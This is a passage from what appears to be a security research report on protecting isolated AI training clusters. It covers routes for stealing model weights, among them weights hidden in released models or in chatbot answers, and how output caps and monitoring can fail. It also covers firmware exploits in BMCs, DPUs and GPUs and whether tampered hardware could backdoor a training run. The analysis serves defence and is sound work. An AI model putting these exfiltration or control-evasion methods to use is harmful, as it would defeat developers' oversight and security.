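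Removable drives can also carry data out without the holder knowing. USBCulprit, malware that researchers described in 2020, searched infected computers for documents and hid encrypted copies on USB drives. The US Defense Department banned removable flash drives after malware called Agent.btz infected its classified networks in 2008. A ban is harder to keep at a site that must import trillions of words of training data, but the operator can at least stop those drives from leaving.

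Data can also leave, less obviously, in failed parts that go back to the manufacturer. A single drive can hold a whole model, and repair staff may have the equipment to read a drive that no longer starts. Encrypting the whole drive protects the data as long as the key is stored somewhere else. Circuit boards are a smaller risk because their main memory loses its contents soon after the power goes off, and their firmware chips are usually far too small for a large model. But those chips have ample room for keys or a record of what the cluster was doing. An implant could save such a record there, and it would leave the site when the board went back for repair.

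Operators can stop data from leaving in parts returned to the manufacturer by destroying every failed part, but they lose the refund. If tampering caused the failure, the part may be the only proof, so an isolated site needs its own laboratory to examine parts before destroying them.

The largest route out of an isolated site is a model that the developer releases deliberately. A released model is a huge file of numbers, and small changes to those numbers are hard to notice. *Data Exfiltration by Compression Attack* (2025) describes how someone who is allowed to take only a trained model out of a protected medical database could hide compressed patient images in it, either in the least significant bits of the model's weights or in extra entries in the file. Adding entries works for small models but makes the file suspiciously large.

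The first method could hide 125 gigabytes in a model with a trillion weights, at one bit per weight. That could hold a copy of another model with about 870 billion weights, compressed to 1.15 bits per weight, so a developer who published a weaker model could in principle release a stronger one inside it. Nobody has shown this at such a scale. Rounding the weights just before release would erase data hidden in the lowest bits, provided that the machine doing the rounding was not compromised.

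A developer who keeps the weights inside may still let the model's answers out. Brown and colleagues modelled a thief who controls the server and hides stolen weights in ordinary answers to accounts that the thief also controls:

*days needed = compressed size ÷ (output per account per day × number of accounts × share that can hide data)*

One example is a model with 1.8 trillion weights at 16 bits each. If each of 200,000 accounts receives ten pages of text a day and a tenth of the output can hide data, stealing the uncompressed weights takes 6,000 days. Compressing them by a factor of 32 cuts this to 188 days. If the defender has a 0.1% chance of noticing the theft each day, compression raises the thief's chance of finishing undetected from about 0.2% to 83%. Adding one image per account per day cuts the time for the compressed model to less than four days.

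These figures are for a public service with a hundred million daily users. At an isolated site where 200 researchers each took out ten pages a day, getting the compressed model out would take more than 500 years. It would take less time if the site exported large amounts of machine-written code or data, as a laboratory using AI to automate its research probably would.

### Limits, shielding and two-person rules

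The draft SL5 standard's main protection against theft is a cap on outgoing data. Dedicated hardware enforces the cap, so it should hold even if an attacker controls every server behind it. Thiergart and colleagues have not yet chosen a figure, and compression makes the choice difficult. To keep the trillion-weight model inside for ten years, the cap for the whole enclave would have to be about 25,000 bits a second, or some 530 words of plain text a second. If the thief could compress the model to 1.15 bits per weight, the cap would have to fall to 3,600 bits, or 76 words, a second. At a tenth of a bit per weight, it would be under seven words a second.

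A tight cap therefore restricts legitimate work too. The draft suggests sending out less, for example by removing a model's intermediate reasoning from its answers or exporting only summarised results. It also calls for monitoring for hidden data, because a cap limits only the volume of what leaves. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) proposes a way to check a model's answers for hidden stolen weights. Neither sending less nor monitoring would reliably stop a 256-bit key, which is short enough to hide almost anywhere.

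Larger transfers between enclaves must travel on encrypted physical media. This is sensible, but drives holding whole models will sometimes leave the building, protected only by guards and a key. A covert channel too slow to carry the model's weights could still leak the key, and a thief who had also stolen the drive would then have the complete model.

The draft requires shielded, windowless rooms to block radio emissions, and shielded racks for the machines that process the most sensitive models. The racks must weaken signals by 100 decibels, a factor of ten billion, at frequencies from 1 kilohertz to 10 gigahertz. In *RAMBO*, the signal half a metre from the computer was 38 decibels stronger than the background noise. Behind such a shield, it would be 62 decibels weaker than the noise, far too faint for that receiver. Guri found that even copper foil around the computer blocked the signal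 effectively.

The shielding specification does not cover frequencies below 1 kilohertz, where slow magnetic signals may pass. A ban on phones and other wireless devices in the protected rooms removes the easiest receiver for them. Power-conditioning equipment is supposed to stop signals in the power lines. Ordinary limits on electrical interference would not stop them, because those limits start at 150 kilohertz or higher and the signals in *PowerHammer* stayed below 24 kilohertz. Thiergart and colleagues have yet to decide whether the racks need the full 100 decibels of shielding, and whether separate secure areas may share power and cooling.

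Shielding can't stop a person from carrying out a drive, so the draft also sets rules for staff. It requires two people to be present in the protected rooms and two people to approve any sensitive operation on the weights. At least one approver must have the highest level of vetting, and the system can enforce joint approval by splitting a cryptographic key between the two. This prevents a dishonest engineer from exporting a model alone, but two could still do it together. Thiergart and colleagues doubt that private companies can vet staff well enough to exclude agents of a capable state.

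The draft has no specific rule for failed drives and returned boards, though a later version may add one. An operator following the draft alone could limit the network to a few thousand bits a second and still send a terabyte of data back to a manufacturer in returned hardware.

### Commands from outside

A saboteur may care more about sending a short command in than about getting data out. Staat, Davidovich and Paar (2025) point out in *Talking to the Airgap* that a command could update or redirect an implant, time its effect to match events outside, or shut it down before investigators find it.

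Earlier methods of sending data into an isolated device needed a suitable sensor on the target. A laser aimed at a status light can deliver 18,200 bits a second from 25 metres, and infrared light can send 100 bits a second to a security camera 130 metres away, but both need a clear line of sight. Staat and colleagues showed that a small computer with no radio can receive radio commands through walls. The metal tracks on its circuit board act as an antenna, and the part of the chip that measures voltages picks up the signal. The attacker needs malicious code already on the device to decode it. An ordinary development board received 1,000 bits a second without errors from 20 metres away. All 14 devices the team tested responded to radio signals, including a drone and several hardware cryptocurrency wallets.

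At that rate, a 32-bit command would arrive in about 0.03 seconds. The command could trigger an implant, but the attacker would still need an outward channel to learn whether the implant had worked.

Staat and colleagues did not test servers or other data centre equipment. Like the devices they tested, a BMC is a small computer that monitors voltages, so it might respond similarly, but a server's metal case would weaken the signal and a shielded rack would probably block it. Controllers for pumps, batteries and cooling units are more similar to the tested devices. This equipment is often in plant rooms or outdoors, where shielding built to protect model weights may not cover it.

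## Tests and attacks on server management controllers

An implant that nobody can contact may have to remain in a working server for months before it acts, and a baseboard management controller (BMC) is a good place for it. In *Lights Out*, a talk at the Black Hat security conference in August 2026, Moore points out that the BMC starts as soon as the server has power, before the main processors run any code, and stops only when the mains supply is cut.

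Whoever controls a server's BMC can install firmware, change how the server boots, and use its keyboard and screen remotely. On some HPE servers, the BMC can also read and write part of the main memory without the operating system detecting it. In 2019, researchers used this access to recover encryption keys from a server that the NotPetya malware had locked.

Reinstalling the operating system on an infected server doesn't clean the BMC, because it overwrites the server's disks, while the BMC keeps its firmware and user accounts on a separate chip. A firmware update may also fail to remove malicious firmware, because the BMC installs the update itself and the malicious firmware can falsely report success.

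### Flaws in the firmware

NVIDIA's offensive security team, which attacks products to find their weaknesses, studied BMC firmware from American Megatrends (AMI) that many server makers use. The team reverse-engineered the firmware without its source code, found 18 vulnerabilities and wrote nine working exploits, one of which took control of the BMC without needing a login. The firmware lacked standard protections against such attacks. NVIDIA's own AI servers, including the DGX H100, use BMCs.

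The team then moved from the BMC to the server itself, where it opened a command line on the main operating system without a password. This was easier because Secure Boot was off on the test machine, but the team also showed that it could turn Secure Boot off by using the BMC to write to the server's boot chip. AMI fixed the flaws after NVIDIA reported them.

Attackers have used a different flaw in AMI's MegaRAC firmware to bypass the BMC's login. The flaw is listed as CVE-2024-54085 in a public catalogue of vulnerabilities and has the maximum severity score of 10. On 25 June 2025, the US cybersecurity agency CISA added it to its list of flaws known to have been exploited, the first BMC flaw on that list. Eclypsium, the firmware security company that discovered the flaw, said on its podcast that CISA checks reports of real attacks before listing anything. The listing is good evidence that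 somebody broke into BMCs this way, but it does not identify the victims or the damage.

The firmware security company Binarly came closer to testing an implant by checking whether BMCs from Supermicro, the company in Bloomberg's unproven spy-chip stories, would accept altered firmware. These BMCs check a digital signature before they install an update. NVIDIA's team had found a way around this check, and Supermicro released a fix in January 2025. *Broken Trust* (Ivanov, 2025) describes how Binarly got around the fix through a new flaw, CVE-2025-7937. Binarly found a similar flaw, CVE-2025-6198, in another Supermicro board. In both cases, the altered firmware passed the check and ran, because the BMC relied on the uploaded file to identify which parts of that file the signature covered.

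CVE-2025-6198 also let an attacker bypass the board's root of trust, a hardware feature meant to stop the BMC from running unapproved firmware. The feature checked only the first program to start, so it missed changes to the operating system that loaded afterwards.

Supermicro patched both flaws, but Binarly bypassed the patches. According to *Have you patched?* (Ivanov, 2026), another round of patches in January 2026 blocked the bypasses. Supermicro took more than a year and three release cycles to fix essentially one mistake, and it was still signing firmware with the same keys.

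The CVE Program's record, *Supermicro BMC firmware update validation bypass* (2025), rates the severity of CVE-2025-6198 at 7.2 out of 10, partly because the attacker first needs administrator rights on the BMC. CISA had seen no exploitation of it in September 2025. Needing administrator rights is an obstacle to a remote hacker, but less of one to somebody who handles the server in a warehouse or at an assembler's before the buyer has changed the factory password. The score may understate the danger from tampering before delivery.

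### How common the weaknesses are

Moore's talk reported the largest recent survey of baseboard management controllers (BMCs). He co-founded runZero, a company that sells software for finding equipment on networks. His team probed the public internet and got answers from 126,151 devices. Of these, 83,659 were BMCs and 27,796 appeared to be decoys, which defenders set up to attract attackers. The team compared the devices it found online with 130,448 devices on organisations' internal networks, nearly all of them BMCs. It also made heavy use of AI models to take apart 282 versions of firmware from 40 vendors, and tried attacks on nine physical servers.

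This work confirmed 123 flaws, nine of them critical. Exploiting most of them requires a valid login, but the team found four ways to gain administrator rights without one. The rates below use a slightly smaller count of internet devices.

| Measure | Public internet | Internal networks |
|---|---|---|
| Devices counted | 125,430 | 130,448 |
| Open to attack without a password, through flaws already known | 2,481 (2.0%) | 10,776 (8.3%) |
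| The same, with the new flaws added | 28,785 (22.9%) | 38,119 (29.2%) |
| Handed out a scrambled password that an attacker could try to crack | 23,288 (18.6%) | 61,817 (47.4%) |

The internet figures include the decoys, which the team did not test. Without them, about 29% of the internet devices would be open to attack, about the same as on internal networks. In a second version of *Lights Out* that month, Moore also counted default and weak passwords, which raised the earlier internal rate to 12% and the new one to 30%. The internal networks belonged to runZero's customers, so they may not be typical.

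The exposed equipment includes AI hardware. In *Out of band, out of mind*, Kerner (2026) reports that some of the affected devices carried a million dollars' worth of GPUs and were reachable through a web login with no password. BTW Media reports that other researchers worked out the factory passwords of two modern Supermicro systems at an unnamed GPU provider but did not log in. The provider later fixed the problem.

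### iLOBleed

Laboratory tests show what an implant in a BMC could do, and iLOBleed is the confirmed case of one in use. The Tehran security company Amnpardaz described it in December 2021. It hid in the firmware of HPE's BMCs, which HPE calls iLO, and attackers used it to wipe the servers of Iranian organisations, according to The Record's *Threat actor uses HP iLO rootkit to wipe servers*. Eclypsium's *The iLOBleed Implant* identifies the affected machines as HPE's eighth- and ninth-generation servers, which lacked a hardware root of trust for the BMC.

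The attackers set iLOBleed to wipe the disks again at intervals, according to a passage from Amnpardaz's report that the forum user no_connection quoted in *Reminder to not expose iLO interfaces due to Implant.ARM.iLOBleed.a rootkit*. Amnpardaz guessed that they wanted to destroy the data again after an administrator had reinstalled the system. When somebody tried to update the BMC's firmware, the malware faked the installation and stayed in place.

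SecurityWeek reports that the malware was first seen in 2020 and that the attacker is unknown, though the quality of the work suggests a state or a similarly capable group. Amnpardaz gave no further details of the victims. It believed the malware's makers had designed it to stay hidden for long periods, which is odd for a tool that ended up erasing disks. The attackers may have used it for spying first or kept it in reserve.

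iLOBleed seems to have got in through publicly known flaws. HPE (2022) identified one that it had patched in 2017, about three years before the first sighting. The victims had probably not installed the patch, although an attacker can sometimes put an older, vulnerable version back.

An implant that wipes disks on a preset schedule needs no outside signal, so it would work behind an air gap. Wiping a GPU server would lose little if the checkpoints are stored elsewhere, but wiping the storage servers could destroy every saved copy of a model in training. A spare copy on drives that are normally unplugged would limit the loss to the work done since that copy was made.

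### Tampering before delivery

An air gap blocks most of the attacks above because they come over a network from outside, but it does not protect against firmware altered before the server arrived.

In the closest test of this, Eclypsium rented a whole server from IBM in 2019, put a backdoor in the firmware of its management controller and returned the machine for other customers to rent, as Tom's Hardware's *Supermicro Servers Can Be Easily Backdoored After All* reports. The next customer of such a server is in much the same position as a developer who buys one that several other parties have handled. The test involved one machine, to which the researcher had full access, so it doesn't show how often anyone puts backdoors in new equipment.

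Loading clean firmware on arrival would remove many such implants, if the installation really takes place. But another component in the same server could still infect the BMC later. The BMC requests identifying data from components such as power supplies, network cards and GPUs, and Moore found that it accepts the responses without checking their source. Some firmware also mishandles malformed responses. He suggests that a counterfeit or second-hand part could attack the BMC this way. If so, a replacement power supply could introduce an implant months after the operator had checked every BMC on delivery.

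### The management network inside the site

The management network that connects a cluster's BMCs still works behind an air gap. InfoQ's *BMC Vulnerabilities Put Thousands of Servers at Risk of Hardware-Level Compromise* (2026) warns that one compromised BMC in a GPU cluster could let an attacker reach the rest.

runZero's *Join Us At Hacker Summer Camp* describes how an attacker could move through this network. Someone who controls a server's operating system can often take over its BMC through a connection inside the machine that asks for no password. From there the attacker can reach other BMCs on the management network and try the same password on each. Many flaws that need no login also work from any machine on the same part of the network.

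The share of vulnerable servers in a training cluster could be much higher or lower than runZero's average of 29%. An ordinary company has servers of many makes and ages, but an AI developer buys thousands of nearly identical ones, so a firmware flaw that attackers can exploit without a password affects either almost all of them or almost none.

An implant that can spread between servers inside the site also helps an attacker who could tamper with only a few machines. A buyer who inspects a small random sample would probably miss the altered servers, and on an open management network one of them might be enough to reach all the others. But the implant would have to spread without guidance from the attacker, and a watchful operator could notice its traffic. Nobody has publicly demonstrated such a spread through an isolated AI cluster.

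To make attacks harder, Moore recommends putting each BMC on its own virtual network, so it can communicate with the administrators' machines but not with other BMCs. He also recommends giving every device a different username and password, and turning off the connection that lets the server control its BMC. Companies that rent out whole servers already turn this connection off, because any customer could otherwise use it to take over the BMC.

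The separation between networks can also fail by accident. On many servers the BMC can share a network socket with the main system. Kerner reports that if such a BMC loses its settings, it may join whatever network the socket is plugged into. At an isolated site the BMC would still be cut off from the internet, but it could end up on the same network as the training machines, where the operator's rules for the management network don't apply.

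### Late patches

An air gap can also delay firmware fixes. Somebody has to carry each update in, the site should examine it first, and installing it may take servers out of a training run. There seems to be no published measurement of this delay at isolated sites. For example, a site that brings in firmware every three months and spends a month examining it would install the average fix about two and a half months after its release.

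That is short compared with the year Supermicro took to produce a working fix. An operator who promptly installed every version would have updated the whole cluster three times and remained vulnerable until January 2026. Waiting for the last version would have given the same final protection with a third of the work. Waiting makes more sense behind an air gap, where remote attackers can't reach the flaw.

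The bet fails if an attacker is already inside. Binarly published working demonstrations of its attacks on Supermicro, and anyone preparing an implant can study them. When Moore presented his findings, vendors had not fixed most of the flaws. About five weeks later, runZero disclosed critical flaws in OpenBMC in a post also called *Lights Out* (todb, 2026). NVIDIA, Dell and Supermicro all build on this open-source firmware. For an isolated site running it, these flaws would have been public well before the next delivery of updates.

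Firmware updates do not fix some weaknesses. BMCs send out scrambled passwords because IPMI, an old protocol for managing servers, requires it. Researchers pointed this out in 2013, and the remedy is to turn IPMI off. Updating firmware also leaves old passwords in place. Moore's team found 694 HPE servers still using the factory password printed on their labels, and 269 of them were running the last firmware HPE released for their model.

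### From a server to a training run

Researchers and attackers have shown that malicious code in a BMC can persist, take control of the server and destroy its data. It could therefore halt work at an isolated site, and could probably slow it too. Moore found commands in BMC firmware from six vendors that limit an AMD processor's power or slow its memory. GPUs in a training run regularly wait for one another's results, so one slow server can hold up many others. Moore did not test whether slowing the main processor would delay training, which depends on how much the GPUs need from it.

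Altering a model is harder. NVIDIA's researchers gained the kind of access that would let a person edit the training program or the data, but they were working interactively and could look around, try things and correct their mistakes. An implant behind an air gap would have to find the right files on its own and then make a change that the developer's tests would miss, which none of these studies attempted.

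The closest evidence is from *PMFault*, in which Chen and Oswald (2023) used a BMC to make a processor calculate wrongly. On one Supermicro board, the BMC could change the processor's voltage, and lowering it produced wrong results in 194 of 253 tests. The calculation ran in an SGX enclave, a protected area that Intel designed to be safe even from the server's administrator. Intel's remote check on the enclave did not cover the BMC, so it would not have revealed the tampering. In 66 of the tests, the error was enough to work out a secret encryption key. Raising the voltage instead permanently destroyed both processors on which they tried it.

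These attacks needed control of the server's software but no physical access. Supermicro told Chen and Oswald that its next generation of boards blocks the attacks. Chen and Oswald also examined a second manufacturer's board and found that its BMC was connected to the voltage supply too.

The errors in *PMFault* were a crude form of sabotage. Chen and Oswald repeated one short calculation on a CPU rather than a GPU, lowered the voltage until something went wrong, and restarted the machine if it crashed. They did not choose what the wrong answer would be. An attacker who wanted to weaken a model this way would need to cause enough errors to matter but not so many that the server crashed, and would have to find that balance without seeing any results.

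## Tests on network cards, DPUs and GPUs

An attacker who controls a server's BMC still has to reach the model. Network cards, data processing units (DPUs) and GPUs handle the model's numbers directly. In October 2026, the firmware security company Eclypsium showed that someone who controls a DPU or a BMC can change a model's answers by altering its weights in memory. Most published tests on these devices assume an attacker who can run code on the machine and see the results, which someone cut off from their implant by an air gap can't do.

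### What each device could alter

Network cards carry gradients between servers, and on many clusters also training data and checkpoints. A tampered card could alter, drop or delay this data. Networks attach a checksum, a short number calculated from the contents, to each packet so that the receiver can detect accidental damage. But the sending card usually calculates the checksum itself, so if it altered the gradients first, the checksum would match the altered version. Encryption between the GPUs, which the draft SL5 standard requires, would expose such a change because the card would not have the key.

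A DPU can do all of this and more, because it runs its own operating system and often sits between the server and its storage. A tampered DPU could alter a checkpoint as the server saves it, or the training program as the server loads it.

The GPU holds the weights, gradients and optimizer state during training. Its firmware starts the chip and manages its speed and power, so altered firmware could slow or stop training. Whether altered firmware could also change the weights depends on how much of the GPU's memory it can access, which varies between designs.

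### Direct memory access

Direct memory access (DMA) lets devices read and write a computer's main memory themselves, so the main processor doesn't spend time copying every block of data. A network card uses DMA to put incoming data where a program will read it. Without restrictions, the card could also read or overwrite the operating system, and security software on the main processor might not detect it.

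The main restriction is the input-output memory management unit (IOMMU), a circuit between the devices and the memory. The operating system sets which areas of memory each device may use, and the IOMMU blocks requests for any others. Confidential computing adds another barrier by encrypting a program's memory, so a device without the key reads only scrambled data.

The IOMMU helps only if the operator has turned it on and the operating system gives out narrow permissions. Even then, it doesn't check the data a device writes to memory it is allowed to use. A network card in a training cluster is allowed to write gradients into GPU memory, so the IOMMU wouldn't stop it from writing false ones. Blocking the card's direct access to GPU memory, as one version of NVIDIA's confidential-computing mode does, would close this route, but training across many servers relies on that access for speed.

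In the conference talk *bootkit in front of a bootkit*, Eclypsium researcher Lyakhov showed that he could use a DPU to attack its own server's memory through direct memory access (DMA). He first bypassed Secure Boot on NVIDIA's BlueField-3 DPU and built what he calls the first known DPU bootkit, malware that loads before the device's operating system.

NVIDIA promotes the same family of DPUs as a security tool. According to TechPowerUp's *NVIDIA Bringing Cybersecurity Platform to Every AI Factory*, NVIDIA's Argus software runs on BlueField and looks for attacks by examining memory, without installing anything on the server. This design is sound against an attacker who has taken over the server, since they can't easily switch off a separate computer. But an attacker who has taken over the DPU could read the server's memory as Argus does.

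### The Eclypsium and NVIDIA demonstration

On 29 October 2026, Eclypsium announced in *Building Trusted AI Infrastructure* that it had worked with NVIDIA to show how compromised equipment could affect a model's reasoning. Lyngaas reported the findings for CNN the same day in *AI hardware can be hacked so chatbots provide dangerous answers, research shows* (2026).

The researchers altered a model's weights in memory after it had passed its usual verification. In one test, the change raised the model's estimate of how likely China was to invade Taiwan. In another, the altered model advised a patient with chest pain to stay at home instead of seeking care at once. The Taiwanese news report *AI硬體漏洞恐操控聊天機器人 報告示警危險回覆影響國安* (何, 2026) adds that such an attack takes less than a minute and that the model's users would not notice it.

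Developers commonly verify a model by comparing its file's hash with the expected one when they load it. This check doesn't cover the copy in memory, which produces the model's answers. International Business Times' *AI Models Could Be Compromised Into Delivering Misinformation, Research Finds* (2026) quotes Eclypsium's term for this, an "integrity gap", and notes that it also affects other data in memory, such as a developer's standing instructions to a model.

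Checking the weights again while the model runs would narrow the gap, but it is slow. According to *Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification for Large Machine Learning Models* (2025), a CPU can need several minutes to hash a 100-gigabyte model, which is longer than the attack. A one-terabyte model would take ten times as long unless many CPUs shared the work. Hashing on the GPU would be faster, but the operator would have to trust the GPU to check itself.

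*AI Donanımı Hacklenebilir* (Kalaycı, 2026), a Turkish account of the CNN story, reports that the attack requires access to a DPU or a BMC and that certain security settings must be off. An attacker who controls the DPU can then read and change code and data in the machine's memory. The figure of less than a minute presumably excludes the time needed to gain that control.

An NVIDIA spokesperson replied that the industry already knew of such scenarios and that strong memory-access protections effectively block this route. Kalaycı reports Eclypsium's view that the value of such controls depends on how operators configure and use them. Both can be right, because the demonstration applies to machines with some protections off. The practical danger depends on how many clusters run without them, and there seems to be no published count.

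An isolated site can turn the protections on everywhere and check every server's settings. That would stop a simple version of the attack, but a firmware implant might turn the protections off again, as NVIDIA researchers did with Secure Boot.

CNN asked two independent hardware security specialists to review the findings, and both considered them credible and worth taking seriously. Their review is weaker evidence than a second team repeating the experiment would be. Eclypsium briefed the NSA and CISA.

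Eclypsium has a commercial interest in the result because it sells software that checks GPUs, servers and BMCs in AI data centres. It also joined an NVIDIA programme for start-ups in December 2025. NVIDIA has a commercial interest too, having announced a security platform meant to guard against hardware attacks. These interests are a reason to doubt claims about how common or urgent the danger is, but less of a reason to doubt that the attack worked, since NVIDIA took part and would have wanted to correct any error about its own equipment.

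Geller (2026), in *Hackers could poison AI models by tampering with core infrastructure*, reports that Eclypsium considers the host machine, with its operating system and graphics drivers, the easiest target. A remote hacker may therefore choose the host over the DPU. Someone tampering with equipment before delivery has more reason to choose the DPU, because the buyer will probably wipe the server's disks and install fresh software but may leave the DPU's firmware alone.

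#### How far the result applies to training

Eclypsium tested trained models in use, whose weights stay fixed, so a changed weight keeps its effect until the operator reloads a clean copy of the model. During training, later steps might undo a small change or build on it, and the demonstration doesn't show which would happen.

The researchers also knew which model they were attacking and could see its answers, unlike the owner of an implant in an isolated cluster. Finding the right weights would also be harder during training, because a large model is spread over many GPUs.

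Tampering with a finished model could still affect training indirectly. Geller quotes a warning from Eclypsium that a subtle change could make a model that writes code choose an unsafe software component or weaken a security check. If a developer's models write much of its training software, one altered model might affect the next. Human reviewers and automatic tests could catch the bad code, but not a weight altered in memory. Nobody has publicly tested this route from start to finish.

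### Flipped bits in GPU memory

Other researchers have altered GPU memory without changing any firmware. A memory chip stores each bit as an electric charge in a cell, and the cells lie in rows. Rapidly and repeatedly accessing one row can flip bits in the rows beside it. Researchers discovered this effect, called Rowhammer, over a decade ago in the memory of ordinary processors.

*GPUHammer* (2025) applied the Rowhammer attack to the GDDR6 memory in NVIDIA's A6000, a workstation GPU that cloud companies also rent out. GPU memory is harder to attack because it is refreshed more often, every 32 milliseconds or less, and may contain defences that the manufacturer has not disclosed. The attack still flipped bits, and a single flip cut one model's accuracy from 80% to about 0.1%.

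One bit can do so much damage because of how computers store numbers. A common 16-bit format uses one bit for the sign, five for an exponent *e* and ten for a fraction *m*:

*weight = ± 2<sup>e − 15</sup> × (1 + m ÷ 1,024)*

The highest bit of the exponent is worth 16, so flipping it from 0 to 1 multiplies the weight by 2<sup>16</sup>, or 65,536. A weight of 0.01 becomes about 655, which is far larger than the numbers added to it. Flipping the lowest bit of the fraction instead changes the same weight by less than 0.1%, which would probably make no difference to the model.

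An operator would notice such damage when first testing the finished model, and probably earlier, from a sudden jump in the loss during training. The experiment therefore shows that an attacker needs very little access to a model's memory to wreck it, but it is much weaker evidence for damage that stays hidden.

*GPUBreach* (2026) demonstrated a more flexible attack, also on NVIDIA GPUs with GDDR6. It used flipped bits to alter the page tables, the GPU's records of which program may use which part of memory. The attacking program could then read and write any part of the GPU's memory. The researchers used this access to leak data and stealthily tamper with code running on the GPU. Such tampering could leave every weight intact, so a hash of the weights would still match even though the GPU was computing incorrectly.

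The *GPUBreach* researchers also took control of the main processor with the IOMMU on. They concluded that drivers, the programs through which the operating system controls a GPU, trust the GPU too much. The IOMMU can confine a GPU to its permitted areas of memory, but it can't protect a driver that reads false information from one of those areas and acts on it. This slightly weakens NVIDIA's reply to Eclypsium, because memory protections may block the route Eclypsium took and still leave others open.

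#### What error correction does

NVIDIA's main recommended defence against Rowhammer is error-correcting code (ECC), which stores extra bits alongside the data. A common form can repair one wrong bit in a group of 64. It can detect two wrong bits but not repair them, and it may miss three or more, or change the data to another wrong value.

ECC fails only when several bit flips fall close together, so it is a good defence while flips are rare. *GPUThor* (2026) produced up to 23,500 times as many flips in GPU memory as earlier attacks and concluded that ECC is not a secure defence for GPUs.

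A rough calculation shows how quickly this happens. *GPUThor* cites an attack on ordinary DDR4 memory that flipped up to 550,000 bits per gigabyte. If such flips fell at random across groups of 64 data bits and eight check bits, each gigabyte would have about 1,400 groups with two wrong bits and about two with three. At a thousandth of that density, only about one gigabyte in 700 would contain any group with two wrong bits.

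| Flips per gigabyte (assumed random) | Groups with two wrong bits | Groups with three wrong bits |
|---|---|---|
| 550 | 0.0014 | Practically none |
| 550,000 | About 1,400 | About 2 |

With purely random flips, ECC would thus raise hundreds of alarms for every error that might slip past it, so an operator who watches the alarms would have a good chance of noticing a crude attack. An attacker who could influence where the flips fell would get more errors past ECC for each alarm. But even a crude attack may be enough for a saboteur who only wants to interrupt a run, because an error that ECC cannot repair usually stops the program that hit it.

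#### Which clusters are exposed

All these experiments used GDDR memory. GPUs for the largest training clusters generally use high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of chips mounted beside the processor, so the results may not carry over to them. *GPUHammer* argues that its analysis applies to other server GPUs, but that claim does not rest on observed bit flips.

The attacks also required the attacker to run a program on the GPU. This is a realistic danger in a cloud data centre, where strangers rent time on the same machines. At an isolated site with one developer, the program would have to come from an insider or arrive hidden in imported software. An attacker with an implant in the GPU's firmware might have simpler ways to alter memory than Rowhammer.

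Shared GPUs can leak data too. Trail of Bits' *LeftoverLocals* (2024) describes how one program could read data that another had left in the fast working memory of some GPUs from AMD, Apple, Qualcomm and Imagination. On one AMD card, the attack recovered about 5.5 megabytes at a time, enough to follow another user's conversation with a chatbot.

### Signed firmware and where it has failed

In Secure Boot, the manufacturer signs a hash of the firmware with a private key, and the device checks the signature with the matching public key. Ideally, the device stores the public key in circuitry that nobody can rewrite. Altered firmware has a different hash, which nobody can sign without the private key.

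Some devices have loaded firmware without checking its signature. *FAARM* (2025) studies an attack that exploits this missing check at startup in Mali GPUs, which are common in phones. An attacker who already controls the operating system's kernel can load altered firmware, bypass memory protections and change a model's results with hardly any loss of speed. The altered firmware can also copy sensitive data out of protected memory at over 40 megabytes a second. At that rate a terabyte would take about seven hours, but the attacker would still have to get the data off the site.

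*FAARM* proposes ordinary signing as the remedy. The most privileged software on the chip would check the manufacturer's signature at startup and reject outdated versions. The paper extends its warning to cloud accelerators, though a flaw in a phone GPU is weak evidence about any particular data-centre chip.

Attackers can also get past the check on devices that have one, as Lyakhov did on BlueField-3 and Binarly did on Supermicro's BMCs.

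Attestation lets the operator see the results of these checks from another machine. In a process NVIDIA describes, the GPU and the host processor supply signed evidence of their condition, and a verification service compares it with known-good values. The system receives secrets, such as the key that decrypts a model, only after this comparison. The process typically takes place once, at startup, so it could reveal altered GPU firmware running at that moment but not a later change to the weights. The operator would also have to check the DPUs separately.

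Newer hardware should reduce some of this exposure. According to VentureBeat, NVIDIA's Rubin systems extend encryption across a whole rack, but most AI deployments still run on insecure infrastructure. Operators of older clusters cannot add such features through software updates alone.

### Devices with little public testing

Some DPUs and workstation GPUs have been audited. Osborne (2026), in *AI's hidden attack surface*, calls AI hardware "the silicon nobody is auditing", which is closer to the truth for other parts of a training cluster.

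| Device | What it handles in training | Public testing | Largest gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPU | Network traffic and storage | BlueField-3 bootkit; Eclypsium's demonstration | Effects on a training run |
| Ordinary network card | Gradients passing between servers | Little in AI clusters | Altered gradients in a working cluster |
| GPU with GDDR memory | Weights, mostly in smaller systems | *GPUHammer*, *GPUBreach*, *GPUThor* | Damage that stays hidden |
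| GPU with HBM | Weights in the largest clusters | Little on Rowhammer | Whether the same attacks work |
| Firmware of data-centre GPUs | Startup, speed and power | Little by outsiders | What altered firmware could reach |
| Switches between GPUs | Nearly all traffic within a rack | Little | Almost everything |

Cost is probably one reason for the gaps. A researcher can buy a used server or a single DPU, but a rack of 72 current GPUs costs millions of dollars, and the rack's switches are of little use on their own. Much of the firmware is also secret. Manufacturers test their own products, and NVIDIA has a capable team for this, but each company chooses which results to publish.

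A switch may therefore have few known flaws only because few people have looked for them. The AI-assisted method that Moore's team used on BMCs could also work on network cards and GPU switches if researchers can obtain the firmware. A state preparing an implant could use the method first.

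## Whether tampered hardware could steer or backdoor a training run

An implant that can change a model's numbers during training could ruin the run, quietly make the model worse, or give it a hidden behaviour chosen by the attacker. Ruining a run takes little skill. Researchers have planted hidden behaviour in small image models through hardware faults during training, but no one has published an experiment doing this to a large language model.

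### Damage, degradation and hidden behaviour

An attacker needs almost no knowledge of the target to do crude damage. A device that overwrites weights with random values will wreck any model, but the operators will see the loss jump and go back to an earlier checkpoint. They lose the work done since that checkpoint and the time it takes to find the faulty device.

Degrading a training run unnoticed is harder because the errors must be large enough to matter but small enough to seem accidental, and the right size depends on the model, the data and the training settings.

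To plant a chosen hidden behaviour, an implant would have to cause particular kinds of errors in particular weights. Its maker would have to know how the model is laid out across the cluster, or the implant would have to work this out itself. If the behaviour depends on a trigger, the trigger must also reach the model later, which is hard to arrange if the model never leaves the site. Banerjee and Aarne also consider "secret loyalties", in which a model works for the attacker across many situations without any trigger. They are unsure whether even poisoned training text could produce one, because it may require very precise changes. Hardware errors would probably be less precise than poisoned text.

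| Outcome | What the implant's maker must know | What the implant must control | Likely sign |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crude damage | Very little | Some numbers that enter the weights | Loss jumps, or the run crashes |
| Quiet degradation | How training responds to errors, and what the operators watch | The size and rate of errors over a long period | Slightly worse scores, easily blamed on data or settings |
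| Chosen hidden behaviour | The model's layout, its stage of training and often the data in use | Particular weights or gradients, in a particular direction | Possibly none in ordinary tests |

### Malicious circuits in finished models

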